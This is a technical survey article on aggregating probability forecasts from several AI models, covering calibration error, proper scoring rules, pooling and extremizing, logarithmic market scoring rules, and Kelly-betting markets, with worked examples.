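# Betting and market mechanisms for aggregating judgments from many AI models

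## Combining forecasts and judging the result

Betting and market mechanisms combine the judgments of several AI models into one probability by having each model stake part of a budget on its answer. The question is usually yes-or-no, such as whether the European Central Bank will cut its main interest rate at its next meeting. The models' answers differ, and whoever asked needs one number to act on. That number should be accurate and calibrated (events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time), and no single participant should be able to easily distort it. Averages and votes, which involve no stakes, are older methods and the baseline that betting has to beat.

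### Measuring a forecast

Judging a forecast requires the question's resolution, the event or procedure that settles whether the answer counts as yes or no. The crudest measure is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right when any forecast above 50% counts as a yes and any below as a no. Accuracy treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike, while calibration takes the stated probability into account. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, when it reports a probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time.

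Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on departures from this. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, credits it to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. One sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of forecasts n_b it holds out of N:

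ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in b − average forecast in b|

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of yes on 50 questions, of which 36 resolve yes, and 30% on another 50, of which 16 resolve yes. The gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies are 0.08 and 0.02, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. The model's accuracy is 70%, counting forecasts above 50% as yes and those below as no.

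A forecaster can have a perfect ECE without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of 100 questions resolve yes, a model that answers 50% every time has an ECE of zero. Suppose a better-informed model answers 95% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 5% on the other fifty, of which 5 resolve yes. Its ECE is worse, at 0.05, but its forecasts are more useful for making decisions. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the same point about a forecaster who always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the event.

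A forecaster can also lower its ECE by reporting dishonestly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a sequence of coin flips followed by events certain not to happen and then events certain to happen. If 100 flips produce 53 heads, a forecaster who honestly gave 50% each time is three points off by chance. Giving 50% on six of the impossible events brings the ECE to zero, because 53 out of 106 is exactly one half. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which always reporting 0.5 drives ECE toward zero as questions accumulate, while reporting the true probabilities leaves it at one third or more. For example, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and no two are alike, each honest report has its own bin. The expected gap in each bin is 2p(1 − p), which averages 1/3 over all p. Wider bins would shrink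 this effect, but ECE is still a diagnostic and a bad basis for payment.

Paying forecasters calls for a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. Some rules that look natural don't have this property. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), considers paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

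The Brier score avoids this. For a yes-or-no question it is the penalty (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. So the Brier score is proper, and misreporting a belief raises the expected score by the squared difference between the report and the belief. In the 100-question example, the constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 and the better-informed model scores 0.0925. Lower is better, so the score ranks them correctly.

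If a forecaster gives probability p to yes, the logarithmic score is ln p if the answer is yes and ln(1 − p) if it is no. Higher scores are better. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier penalty is 1.

### Votes, pools and extremizing

Suppose three models answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A majority vote returns "yes" and discards the probabilities. The median is 0.7. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasts, here 0.733 with equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces it back at least to Stone in 1961. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, treat the mean, the median and the vote as one family: the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the reports,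 the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances, and the vote minimizes the number of disagreements. When they had three vision models guess weights and prices from photographs, the median clearly beat the mean, because a single extreme guess can shift the mean a lot. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the choice between mean and median matters less for them.

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescales it so that the probabilities of yes and no add to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With equal weights, the three models' odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.76.

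Log-odds are a natural scale for combining forecasts because, under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence adds its strength to the prior log-odds. The logarithmic pool is therefore the belief of someone who has seen evidence of average strength. Neyman uses a coin example to explain why one might average the evidence instead of adding it up. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. The reports are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

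The usual correction is extremizing, which pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, typically by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. If the forecasters start from even odds and their evidence is independent given the outcome, the correct factor for an equal-weight logarithmic pool is the number of forecasters, which is equivalent to multiplying their odds together. Real evidence overlaps, so the factors used in practice are smaller. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed √3, about 1.73. These choices give the following results for the three models.

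| Method | Combined forecast | Brier penalty if yes | Brier penalty if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Linear pool | 0.733 | 0.071 | 0.538 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.760 | 0.058 | 0.577 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by √3 | 0.880 | 0.014 | 0.774 |
| Odds multiplied | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.939 |
| Majority vote, read as certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy is the same for every row. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove that for two reports, the average, the logarithmic pool and the product of odds each exceed one half exactly when the reports sum to more than 1. They also work out when each rule is correct. Averaging is right when only one report applies and nobody knows which, as when a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Multiplying odds is right when the evidence is independent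 and the shared prior is one half. The logarithmic pool is right when both sources repeat the same evidence, or when two independent sources have each doubled their log-odds through overconfidence.

### Why an average is usually underconfident

The Brier penalty of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual penalties, and the difference is exactly the variance of the forecasts. If the answer is yes, the models at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 have a mean penalty of 0.087, while their linear pool has a penalty of 0.071. The best model may still do better than the pool, and averaging does not guarantee good calibration.

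Satopää gives the example of two calibrated doctors, one who reads a patient's scan and one who reads a blood test. Each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Anyone who saw both results would put it higher, but every kind of mean of the two forecasts is 0.9.

In an example from *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, averaging two calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. Over three equal periods of days, one expert forecasts 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the other forecasts 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If both are calibrated, the event must happen on two thirds of the days in the first and last periods and never in the middle one. The average forecast is 1/2 in the first and last periods and 1/3 in the middle one, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.22, while each expert's is zero. The average still has a better Brier score than either expert, 0.204 against 0.222, but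 someone who had learned what each pair of forecasts implies would score 0.148.

The general argument is short. If a forecast X is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. A weighted average M = Σ wᵢXᵢ of calibrated forecasts thus has covariance Σ wᵢVar(Xᵢ) with the outcome. Its own variance is smaller, because disagreements partly cancel:

Var(M) = Σ wᵢVar(Xᵢ) − Σ_{i<j} wᵢwⱼVar(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)

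For the average to be calibrated, the covariance and the variance would have to be equal. They differ if two forecasters with positive weight ever disagree, and outcomes then vary more widely than the average does, so the average is underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) likewise finds that the shortfall grows with the expected disagreement. Using a median or another kind of mean does not avoid the problem. Satopää shows that an aggregate cannot, in practice, use all the information in the reports if it always falls strictly between the lowest and highest when they differ.

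This argument supports extremizing, with two qualifications. Extremizing should push the average away from the base rate, which is often not 50%. In the example of the two experts, the base rate is 4/9, and pushing away from 50% would leave an average of 1/2 unchanged. The argument also assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. When individual forecasts are overconfident, averaging can improve calibration by making them less extreme, a result that *Forecast combinations* credits to Hora.

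Evidence from language models is mixed on whether rescaling log-odds improves forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested combination rules on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. A single run of the forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging the forecasts from ten runs lowered the score to 0.1140, and taking their median lowered it to 0.1138. Multiplying the log-odds of the mean by √3 lowered it to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had given. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a factor and may also shift them. On later ForecastBench questions, it worsened the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, originally 0.1517, by 1.7%. This may be partly because the scaling was applied to single forecasts rather than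 averages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from the economic database DBnomics, so no single factor would suit both.

### What averaging and voting leave out

None of these rules gives participants a reason to be honest. Suppose nine models answer 0.5 and a tenth, whose owner wants a high number, answers 0.9999. The linear pool moves to 0.55 and the logarithmic pool to 0.72. The median stays at 0.5, but only because the tenth answer has no effect on it, and it would stay there even if the tenth model were the only one with the facts.

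A related drawback of equal weights is that they count ignorance as a forecast of 50%. If one model has good grounds for 0.95 and four others answer 0.5 because they know nothing about the matter, the linear pool is 0.59. The weights also stay the same after a hundred questions on which the same model was right and the others were guessing.

An operator could reward honest forecasts by paying each model according to its Brier score, but it would still need a way to weight the forecasts when combining them. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) review ways to set these weights. A central system can learn them if it can see the models' internal states or private documents, but independent services will not normally share these. It can instead ask the models how confident they are, but a model's stated confidence may be badly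 calibrated, and a service that wants influence has an incentive to exaggerate.

Advocates of betting reply that stakes give more weight to informed models. They argue that a model will bet heavily if it predicts that it will outperform the others, and bet little or nothing if it has nothing to add. The stakes can then be used as weights when pooling the forecasts, and Luo and colleagues train models to set such stakes. The claim fails if the models' confidence doesn't match their knowledge, since an overconfident model will also bet heavily.

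Another claim for betting markets is that distorting a forecast costs money. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) describes market scoring rules, the best known of which is Robin Hanson's logarithmic version (the LMSR). A trader, here any model that places bets, can change the current forecast to any value. When the question resolves, the trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, and pays if the difference is negative. Suppose the rule uses the Brier score, with one dollar for each point, and the forecast stands at 0.7. A trader that believes the probability is 0.7 but moves the forecast to 0.9 expects to lose (0.9 − 0.7)², or four cents, whereas it would lose nothing by misreporting to a plain average. This penalty won't deter a trader that stands to gain more than four cents elsewhere from the higher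 forecast.

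## How a market maker turns bets into a probability

Large prediction markets usually match traders with one another. A trader posts an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and the offer stays on a list, called the limit order book, until somebody accepts it. This works with thousands of traders, but with five models there may be nobody willing to take the other side of a bet. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) gives an extreme case in which one trader knows something about an event and all the others know that they know nothing about it. None of the others will bet, so the informed trader's knowledge never affects the price. Even traders who know something have reason to hold back. One side of a bet wins what the other loses, so an offer to bet suggests that the trader making it has better information.

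Language models also can't leave an offer open and watch for a reply, because they have no memory between calls (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). A program has to prompt the model again at every turn with the price history and the model's current holdings.

An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, solves both problems. Models can then trade one at a time, and a single informed model can move the price. The operator has to subsidize the program because informed traders profit at its expense. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the subsidy is worth paying while traders are scarce, but once there are enough traders, an order book works without a subsidy. The subsidy costs nothing if one operator runs all the models and pays them in credits that have no other use, but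 the operators of independent services would want real money.

### A scoring rule shared in sequence

The market scoring rules described in the previous section are market makers of this kind. If the operator posts a starting forecast r₀ and traders replace it in turn with r₁, r₂ and so on, trader t receives its own score and pays its predecessor's, for a total of

s(r_t) − s(r_{t−1}).

The trader can't change the earlier forecast, so under a proper rule it still does best by reporting what it believes. A trader that agrees with the current forecast can leave it alone and lose nothing. The payment can be negative, so each trader must first deposit the most it could lose.

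When the payments are added up, every score cancels except the first and the last, so the operator pays s(r_T) − s(r₀) in total. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, concludes that a thousand trades cost the operator no more than one trade that ends at the same forecast. The mechanism is an ordinary scoring rule when there is one trader and becomes a market when there are many.

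The argument for honesty assumes that a trader thinks only about its current trade. A trader that can come back later may gain by bluffing or delaying.

### Deriving the LMSR

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) uses the score b ln p, where b is a positive number chosen by the operator. A trader that moves the probabilities from p to p′ therefore receives b ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ) if outcome i happens.

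Selling shares can produce exactly the same payoffs. Suppose a share of outcome i pays $1 if i happens and nothing otherwise, and let qᵢ be the number of such shares that traders hold. The operator needs a cost function C, so that a trade from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). If i happens, the trader's profit is

(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − (C(q′) − C(q)).

This equals b ln p′ᵢ − b ln pᵢ for every possible trade if qᵢ − C(q) = b ln pᵢ, or equivalently pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C(q))/b). The probabilities must sum to one, and that determines both the cost function and the prices:

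C(q) = b ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

The price pᵢ is also the slope of C, which is the cost per share of buying a tiny additional amount of outcome i. Buying shares of an outcome raises its price, so each successive share in a large order costs more. A complete set, meaning one share of every outcome, costs and pays exactly $1, so no trader can make a sure profit by buying or selling complete sets.

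Suppose a yes-or-no question has b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5, and a trader believes the probability of yes is 0.8. To move the price to 0.8, the trader buys 100 ln 4 = 138.6 yes shares, which cost 100 ln 2.5 = $91.6, or about 66 cents each on average. If the answer is yes, the shares pay $138.6 and the trader gains $47.0. If the answer is no, it loses the $91.6. The trader therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = $19.3.

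Now suppose another trader thinks the right figure is 0.6 and moves the price back down by buying no shares.

| Trade | Profit if yes | Profit if no |
|---|---|---|
| Price moves from 0.5 to 0.8 | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |
| Price moves from 0.8 to 0.6 | −$28.8 | +$69.3 |
| Both traders together | +$18.2 | −$22.3 |

The bottom row shows what the operator pays. This is 100 ln(0.6/0.5) if the answer is yes and 100 ln(0.4/0.5) if it is no, the same as if one trader had moved the price straight from 0.5 to 0.6. If the answer is no, the operator makes money because the traders made the forecast less accurate overall.

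The expected gain of $19.3 has a general form. A trader with beliefs π that moves the price from p to π expects

Σᵢ πᵢ × b ln(πᵢ/pᵢ) = b × D(π‖p),

where D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here D is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193, and multiplying by 100 gives the $19.3. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, derive the same expression as part of a more general payoff rule. A trader that stops at some other price r gives up b × D(π‖r). In the example, stopping short at 0.7 cuts the expected gain to $16.7, and overshooting to 0.9 cuts it to $14.8. The gain also depends on the belief being right. If events to which this trader gives 80% happen only half the time, it loses $22.3 per trade on average.

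If the market starts with equal probabilities for n outcomes, the operator can lose at most b ln n. This happens when traders push the price of the true outcome from 1/n to 1. For a yes-or-no question with b = 100, the maximum loss is $69.3. An operator with its own forecast can use that as the starting price instead. If it starts at 0.9 and its forecast is calibrated, it expects to lose at most $32.5, which is b times the entropy of the forecast. However, its worst-case loss rises to $230 because the unlikely answer may turn out to be true.

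The logarithmic rule also suits linked questions. Suppose a model can predict how the euro would react to an interest rate cut but not whether the cut will happen. It can bet on the reaction, and the bet is cancelled if there is no cut. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only one under which such a bet never changes the probability of the cut. One market covering every combination of ten yes-or-no questions has a maximum loss of 10 × b ln 2, the same as ten separate markets combined. The obstacle is computation, since 30 such questions have more than a billion combinations.

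### Choosing b

A trader that spends m dollars on yes shares moves the price from p to p′, where

1 − p′ = (1 − p) × exp(−m/b).

A larger b thus makes the price harder to move and the operator's maximum loss larger.

| b | Price after a $100 bet on yes, starting from 0.5 | Cost of moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | Operator's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.991 | $22.9 | $17.3 |
| 100 | 0.816 | $91.6 | $69.3 |
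| 400 | 0.611 | $366.5 | $277.3 |

*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing b. If b is too small, tiny trades swing the price. If it is too large, the price barely moves and the operator underwrites a large subsidy. A platform with many markets will struggle to find one value that suits them all. Moving the price close to 0 or 1 is expensive at any b. With b = 100, moving it from 0.5 to 0.99 costs $391.

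Even an operator with unlimited money has to choose b carefully. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, 2017) separates three sources of error. Sampling error arises because traders have only noisy information, and it vanishes as the number of traders grows. Market-maker bias is a distortion that the market maker itself introduces, and convergence error remains while the price is still moving. The choice of b trades off market-maker bias against convergence error.

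Simulations in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers* (Sethi and Vaughan, 2016) give an idea of the size of the bias. The simulated traders were risk-averse, had finite budgets, and could trade as often as they liked. For a range of trader preferences, the price settled close to a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the starting price. Each trader's weight was its budget, and the starting price's weight was the operator's maximum loss. By this approximation, ten traders with $100 each who all believe 0.8 would move a price that started at 0.5 to 0.795 with b = 25, 0.781 with b = 100, and 0.735 with b = 400. The operator knows its own starting price and maximum loss, so it can subtract their effect and recover the traders' average.

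In *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran an LMSR whose traders were small trained programs that could each buy one share at a time. They tried 441 combinations of b, starting cash and how often traders arrived, and found that performance was sensitive to these settings, especially b. They also report that an earlier market of this design reached 89.4% accuracy at predicting whether scientific findings would replicate, but only on the roughly one third of test cases where any trader bought a share. If no one trades, the price stays where the operator set it, even though the market maker is always open.

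### When the price is only the last opinion

Under the LMSR, the best immediate trade for a trader that has ample funds and cares only about expected profit is to move the price all the way to its own belief. As Hossain and colleagues note, the market's forecast is therefore always the last belief submitted, not an average. If three models believe 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and don't update their beliefs on the price, the final forecast could be any of these values, depending on which model trades last. The linear pool from the previous section gives 0.733 in any order. The LMSR's payments reward accuracy, but they arrive only after the question resolves, too late to improve this forecast.

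The market pools the traders' judgments only if the traders have limited budgets, are risk-averse or learn from the price. The table shows the effect of budgets and risk aversion when each of the three models trades once, with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5.

| Traders | Final price, order 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | Final price, order 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ample budgets | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| $20 each | 0.726 | 0.600 |
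| $5 each | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Ample budgets, risk-averse | 0.796 | 0.666 |

With $20 each, most of the models run out of money before the price reaches their belief, so earlier trades still affect the final price. Order still matters, because the model at 0.6 can afford to reverse part of the price change the others caused. With $5 each, order doesn't matter, but the price ends up below all three beliefs because the models together can't move it far from its starting point.

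Budgets also limit how much error a trader with faulty information can add to the market. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) shows this for traders that move the market only part of the way to their beliefs when they can't afford to move it further. Splitting a budget among copies of a model gains nothing in a yes-or-no LMSR, where two copies with $50 each and the same belief move the price exactly as far as one model with $100. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) calls this property budget additivity and extends it to more complicated markets.

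A risk-averse trader stops before the price reaches its belief, because each further share adds more risk than it is worth. Economists often model this with exponential utility, in which a number τ, in dollars, measures how much risk the trader tolerates. Maximizing that utility against an LMSR gives

new log-odds = (τ × trader's log-odds + b × current log-odds) / (τ + b).

Each trade is thus a logarithmic pool of the trader's belief and the current price. The last row of the table uses τ = b = 100, so each model moves the log-odds halfway to its own belief. The last trader then has half the total weight and the first has an eighth. If the models keep taking turns until no more trades occur, their weights even out and the price settles at 0.703 in either order.

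Other kinds of risk aversion lead to other averages. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds that, for a broad class of risk-averse traders, the price settles at a weighted power mean of their beliefs. Power means include the arithmetic and geometric means. Sethi and Vaughan show that when traders have finite budgets, the final price can still depend somewhat on the order in which they trade.

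Language models have no built-in reason to follow any of these formulas, so the operator may have to impose a betting rule. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten models $100 and ran an LMSR with b = 100 for three rounds per question, with the models betting in random order. A model bet only if its stated confidence exceeded the price of its preferred answer, and it staked a share of its wealth equal to the difference. For example, a model with $100 that is 80% sure and sees a price of 0.50 stakes $30, which moves the price to 0.63. Because the price stops short of the model's own 0.80, other models have more room to influence the result. This pooling comes from the staking rule, which the paper describes as a heuristic that is not optimal for a trader in an LMSR.

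The final forecast is the last trader's opinion, but this doesn't matter if traders learn from the price, because that opinion then takes the others into account. In the easiest of Galanis's experiments, three traders each see one of three independent signals, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the answer is yes if at least two signals are yes. Suppose all three are yes. The first trader knows only its own signal and moves the price to 0.75. The second trader can infer from this price that the first signal was yes, combine it with its own, and move the price to 1. If the second and third traders ignored the price, each would arrive at 0.75 from its own signal, and the price would stay there. Language models usually got this case right, but when the puzzle required a longer chain of inference, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.5.

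### The link with no-regret learning

Chen and Vaughan give a different kind of argument for market makers, based on online learning. In the standard problem, an algorithm divides its weight among N experts. In each round, every expert has a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of theirs. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary picks the losses.

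To turn a market maker into a no-regret algorithm, one treats each expert as an outcome. Whenever expert i incurs a loss ℓ, a simulated trader sells εℓ shares of outcome i, where ε is a small number. The algorithm uses the resulting prices as its weights. With the LMSR, an expert whose losses add up to Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−εLᵢ/b), which gives the well-known Weighted Majority algorithm.

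The bound on regret comes from the bound on the operator's loss. Call the maximum loss B, and let φ measure how quickly prices respond to trades. Over T rounds, the simulated market maker can't lose more than B. The money that changes hands in each round differs from the current price times the number of shares by at most ε²φ/2. Putting these together and dividing by ε gives

regret ≤ B/ε + εφT/2,

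and the best choice of ε reduces the right-hand side to √(2BφT). For the LMSR, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 167, or less than 0.017 per round.

The correspondence also gives another way to understand b. The LMSR's prices are the probabilities p that maximize

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ − b Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The first term favors the outcome whose shares traders have bought most. The second term favors equal probabilities, and its effect is stronger when b is larger. Machine learning researchers call the second term a regularizer, and it keeps prices from jumping after every trade. Chen and Vaughan show that every market maker with a convex cost function works this way, with its own regularizer.

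They suggest that this helps explain why such markets forecast accurately, since the market maker in effect treats trades as training data, but the theorem does not guarantee accuracy. Its experts are the possible outcomes, and its losses are the trades, whether or not those trades reflect knowledge. If nine out of ten models buy yes shares for the same bad reason, the price rises and the regret bound still holds. Nor does the theorem ensure that the price will be nearly as accurate as the best trader. That would require treating the traders as the experts and their forecasting errors as the losses, which happens under certain betting rules when budgets grow with success.

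## Budgets that grow with accuracy

An operator that asks the same models many questions can let their gains and losses carry over. Each model starts with a budget, bets on the first question, collects any winnings when the question resolves, and bets on the next question with its new balance. Models with good records can then make larger bets and move the price further. How well this works depends on how much of its budget each model stakes.

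### Kelly betting

Suppose a yes share costs 75 cents and a model gives yes a probability of 0.9. At that probability, each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a model that maximizes expected profit stakes its whole budget and loses all of it the first time the answer is no. The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by J. Kelly, instead maximizes the expected logarithm of the budget. Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor that follows a different rule.

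A model with belief p that faces a lower price c, and spends a fraction f of its budget on yes shares, has an expected log budget (up to a constant) of

p ln(1 − f + f/c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = (p − c)/(1 − c), which is 60% of the budget in the example. If the model's belief is below the price, it spends (c − p)/c of its budget on no shares. In both cases, a yes outcome multiplies its budget by p/c and a no outcome multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − c). The result is the same as if the model spent a fraction p of its budget on yes shares and the rest on no shares, because a yes share and a no share together are equivalent to cash.

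Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what happens when every trader bets this way. Their market has no subsidy, and the price is the one at which traders want equal numbers of yes and no shares. Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the money, so that the shares add up to 1. On the second description of Kelly betting, traders spend Σ wᵢpᵢ on yes shares and receive Σ wᵢpᵢ/c if the answer is yes. That must equal all the money in the market, so

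c = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The price is a linear pool with the traders' budgets as weights. After a yes, trader i's share of the money becomes

wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ,

which is Bayes' rule, with wᵢ as the prior probability that trader i is the one to believe. The same holds after a no, with 1 − p in place of p.

Take two models with $50 each that believe 0.9 and 0.6. The price is 0.75.

| | Model at 0.9 | Model at 0.6 |
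|---|---|---|
| Bet | $30 on 40 yes shares | $10 on 40 no shares |
| Budget after a yes | $60 | $40 |
| Budget after a no | $20 | $80 |

If the first answer is yes, the models' shares of the money become 0.6 and 0.4, and the price on the next question will be 0.78 if they give the same forecasts again. If the first answer is no, that price will be 0.66. The price on the first question was the plain average of the two forecasts, so any advantage over averaging has to come from later changes in the models' shares.

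Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders betting repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The traders started with equal budgets, and each had a fixed belief drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price tracked the observed frequency of the event very closely, only because money moved to the traders whose beliefs were closest to that frequency.

### A guarantee and its limit

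The market's record can be compared with each trader's using log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Let L be the market's total over all questions and Lᵢ trader i's. Each question multiplies trader i's share of the money by the ratio of its probability for the right answer to the market's, so its final share is wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ). No trader can hold more than all the money, and therefore

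L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

This holds for every trader and any sequence of questions and answers. If ten models start with equal budgets, the market's total log loss exceeds the best model's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Over 1,000 questions, that is at most 0.0023 per question. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, whereas the LMSR regret bound in the previous section grows with the square root of that number. The new bound also concerns the traders' forecasts, which the earlier one did not.

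However, the same reasoning shows that the market can't beat its best trader over the whole series. If its log loss were lower than every trader's, every trader's share of the money would have shrunk, which is impossible because the shares always add up to 1. A plain average of the models' probabilities can beat every model. Suppose that on odd-numbered questions model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.3, and that on even-numbered questions they swap. Each model has a log loss of 1.31 per pair of questions. The average always gives the right answer 0.6, for a log loss of 1.02 per pair. The Kelly market, starting with equal budgets, also gives the first right answer 0.6. Model A then has three quarters of the money just before it does badly, so the price of the next right answer falls to 0.45. The market's log loss for the pair is 1.31, the same as each model's,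 and the budgets are equal again. Models whose strengths differ by topic could produce this pattern if the topics alternate.

Smaller bets reduce the problem. Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, usually to limit their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting by a trader whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)c, a weighted average of the trader's own probability p and the market price c. Each trader's weight in the price is then proportional to λ times its budget. If both models in the alternating example stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, the market's log loss per pair falls to about 1.07. However, the market takes longer to identify a model that really is better. In the simulation with 100 traders, stakes of a fifth also made the price more volatile. The price behaved like a frequency in which each round counts 4% less than the one after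 it, which would be an advantage only if the true probability were changing.

The guarantee also depends on how the traders bet. If an accurate trader bets badly, a Kelly bettor with worse forecasts can take its money and make the price less accurate. For this reason, Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest offering Kelly betting as an explicit option. An operator of language models could go further and compute the stakes from the models' stated probabilities.

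But the derivation assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, so a model that accounts for this effect may not report its true estimate. The effect is large in a market with two models. If the model whose estimate is 0.9 can predict that the other will report 0.6, it maximizes its expected log budget by reporting 0.84, because a higher report would raise the price it pays.

### How attitudes to risk determine the pooling rule

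Kelly bettors produce a linear pool because their utility is the logarithm of their budget. Other utility functions produce other pools. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) derives several of them for markets whose traders are trained programs. The table applies these pools to three models with equal budgets and beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Utility of a budget W | Price when the market clears | Price for the three models |
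|---|---|---|
| W, with no debt allowed | Fraction of the money bet on yes | 0.667 |
| ln W | Arithmetic mean, weighted by budget | 0.733 |
| Isoelastic, η = 2 | Between the arithmetic and geometric means | 0.746 |
| −exp(−W) | Geometric mean with equal weights, rescaled | 0.760 |

A trader in the first row maximizes only expected profit, so it stakes its whole budget on one side. The numbers of yes and no shares then match only when the price equals the fraction of the money bet on yes, here two thirds. Storkey gives the price in this case as the budget-weighted median, which would be 0.7, but that isn't quite right because yes and no shares cost different amounts.

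With exponential utility (the last row), a trader's bets don't depend on its budget, so budgets don't affect the price. A model that has won a hundred bets has no more influence than one that has lost a hundred. Each trader also counts equally, so an owner could double a model's weight by entering it as two traders.

Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, study the isoelastic family, with utility (W^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) for a positive number η. A larger η means more aversion to risk, and the case η = 1 is logarithmic utility. These traders always scale their bets with their budgets, so splitting one into two with half the money each leaves the price unchanged. (A copy that arrives with a new budget of its own does change it.) The price is again a budget-weighted mean, but each belief is first adjusted toward the price. For a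 yes-or-no question,

adjusted log-odds = (1/η) × trader's log-odds + (1 − 1/η) × log-odds of the price.

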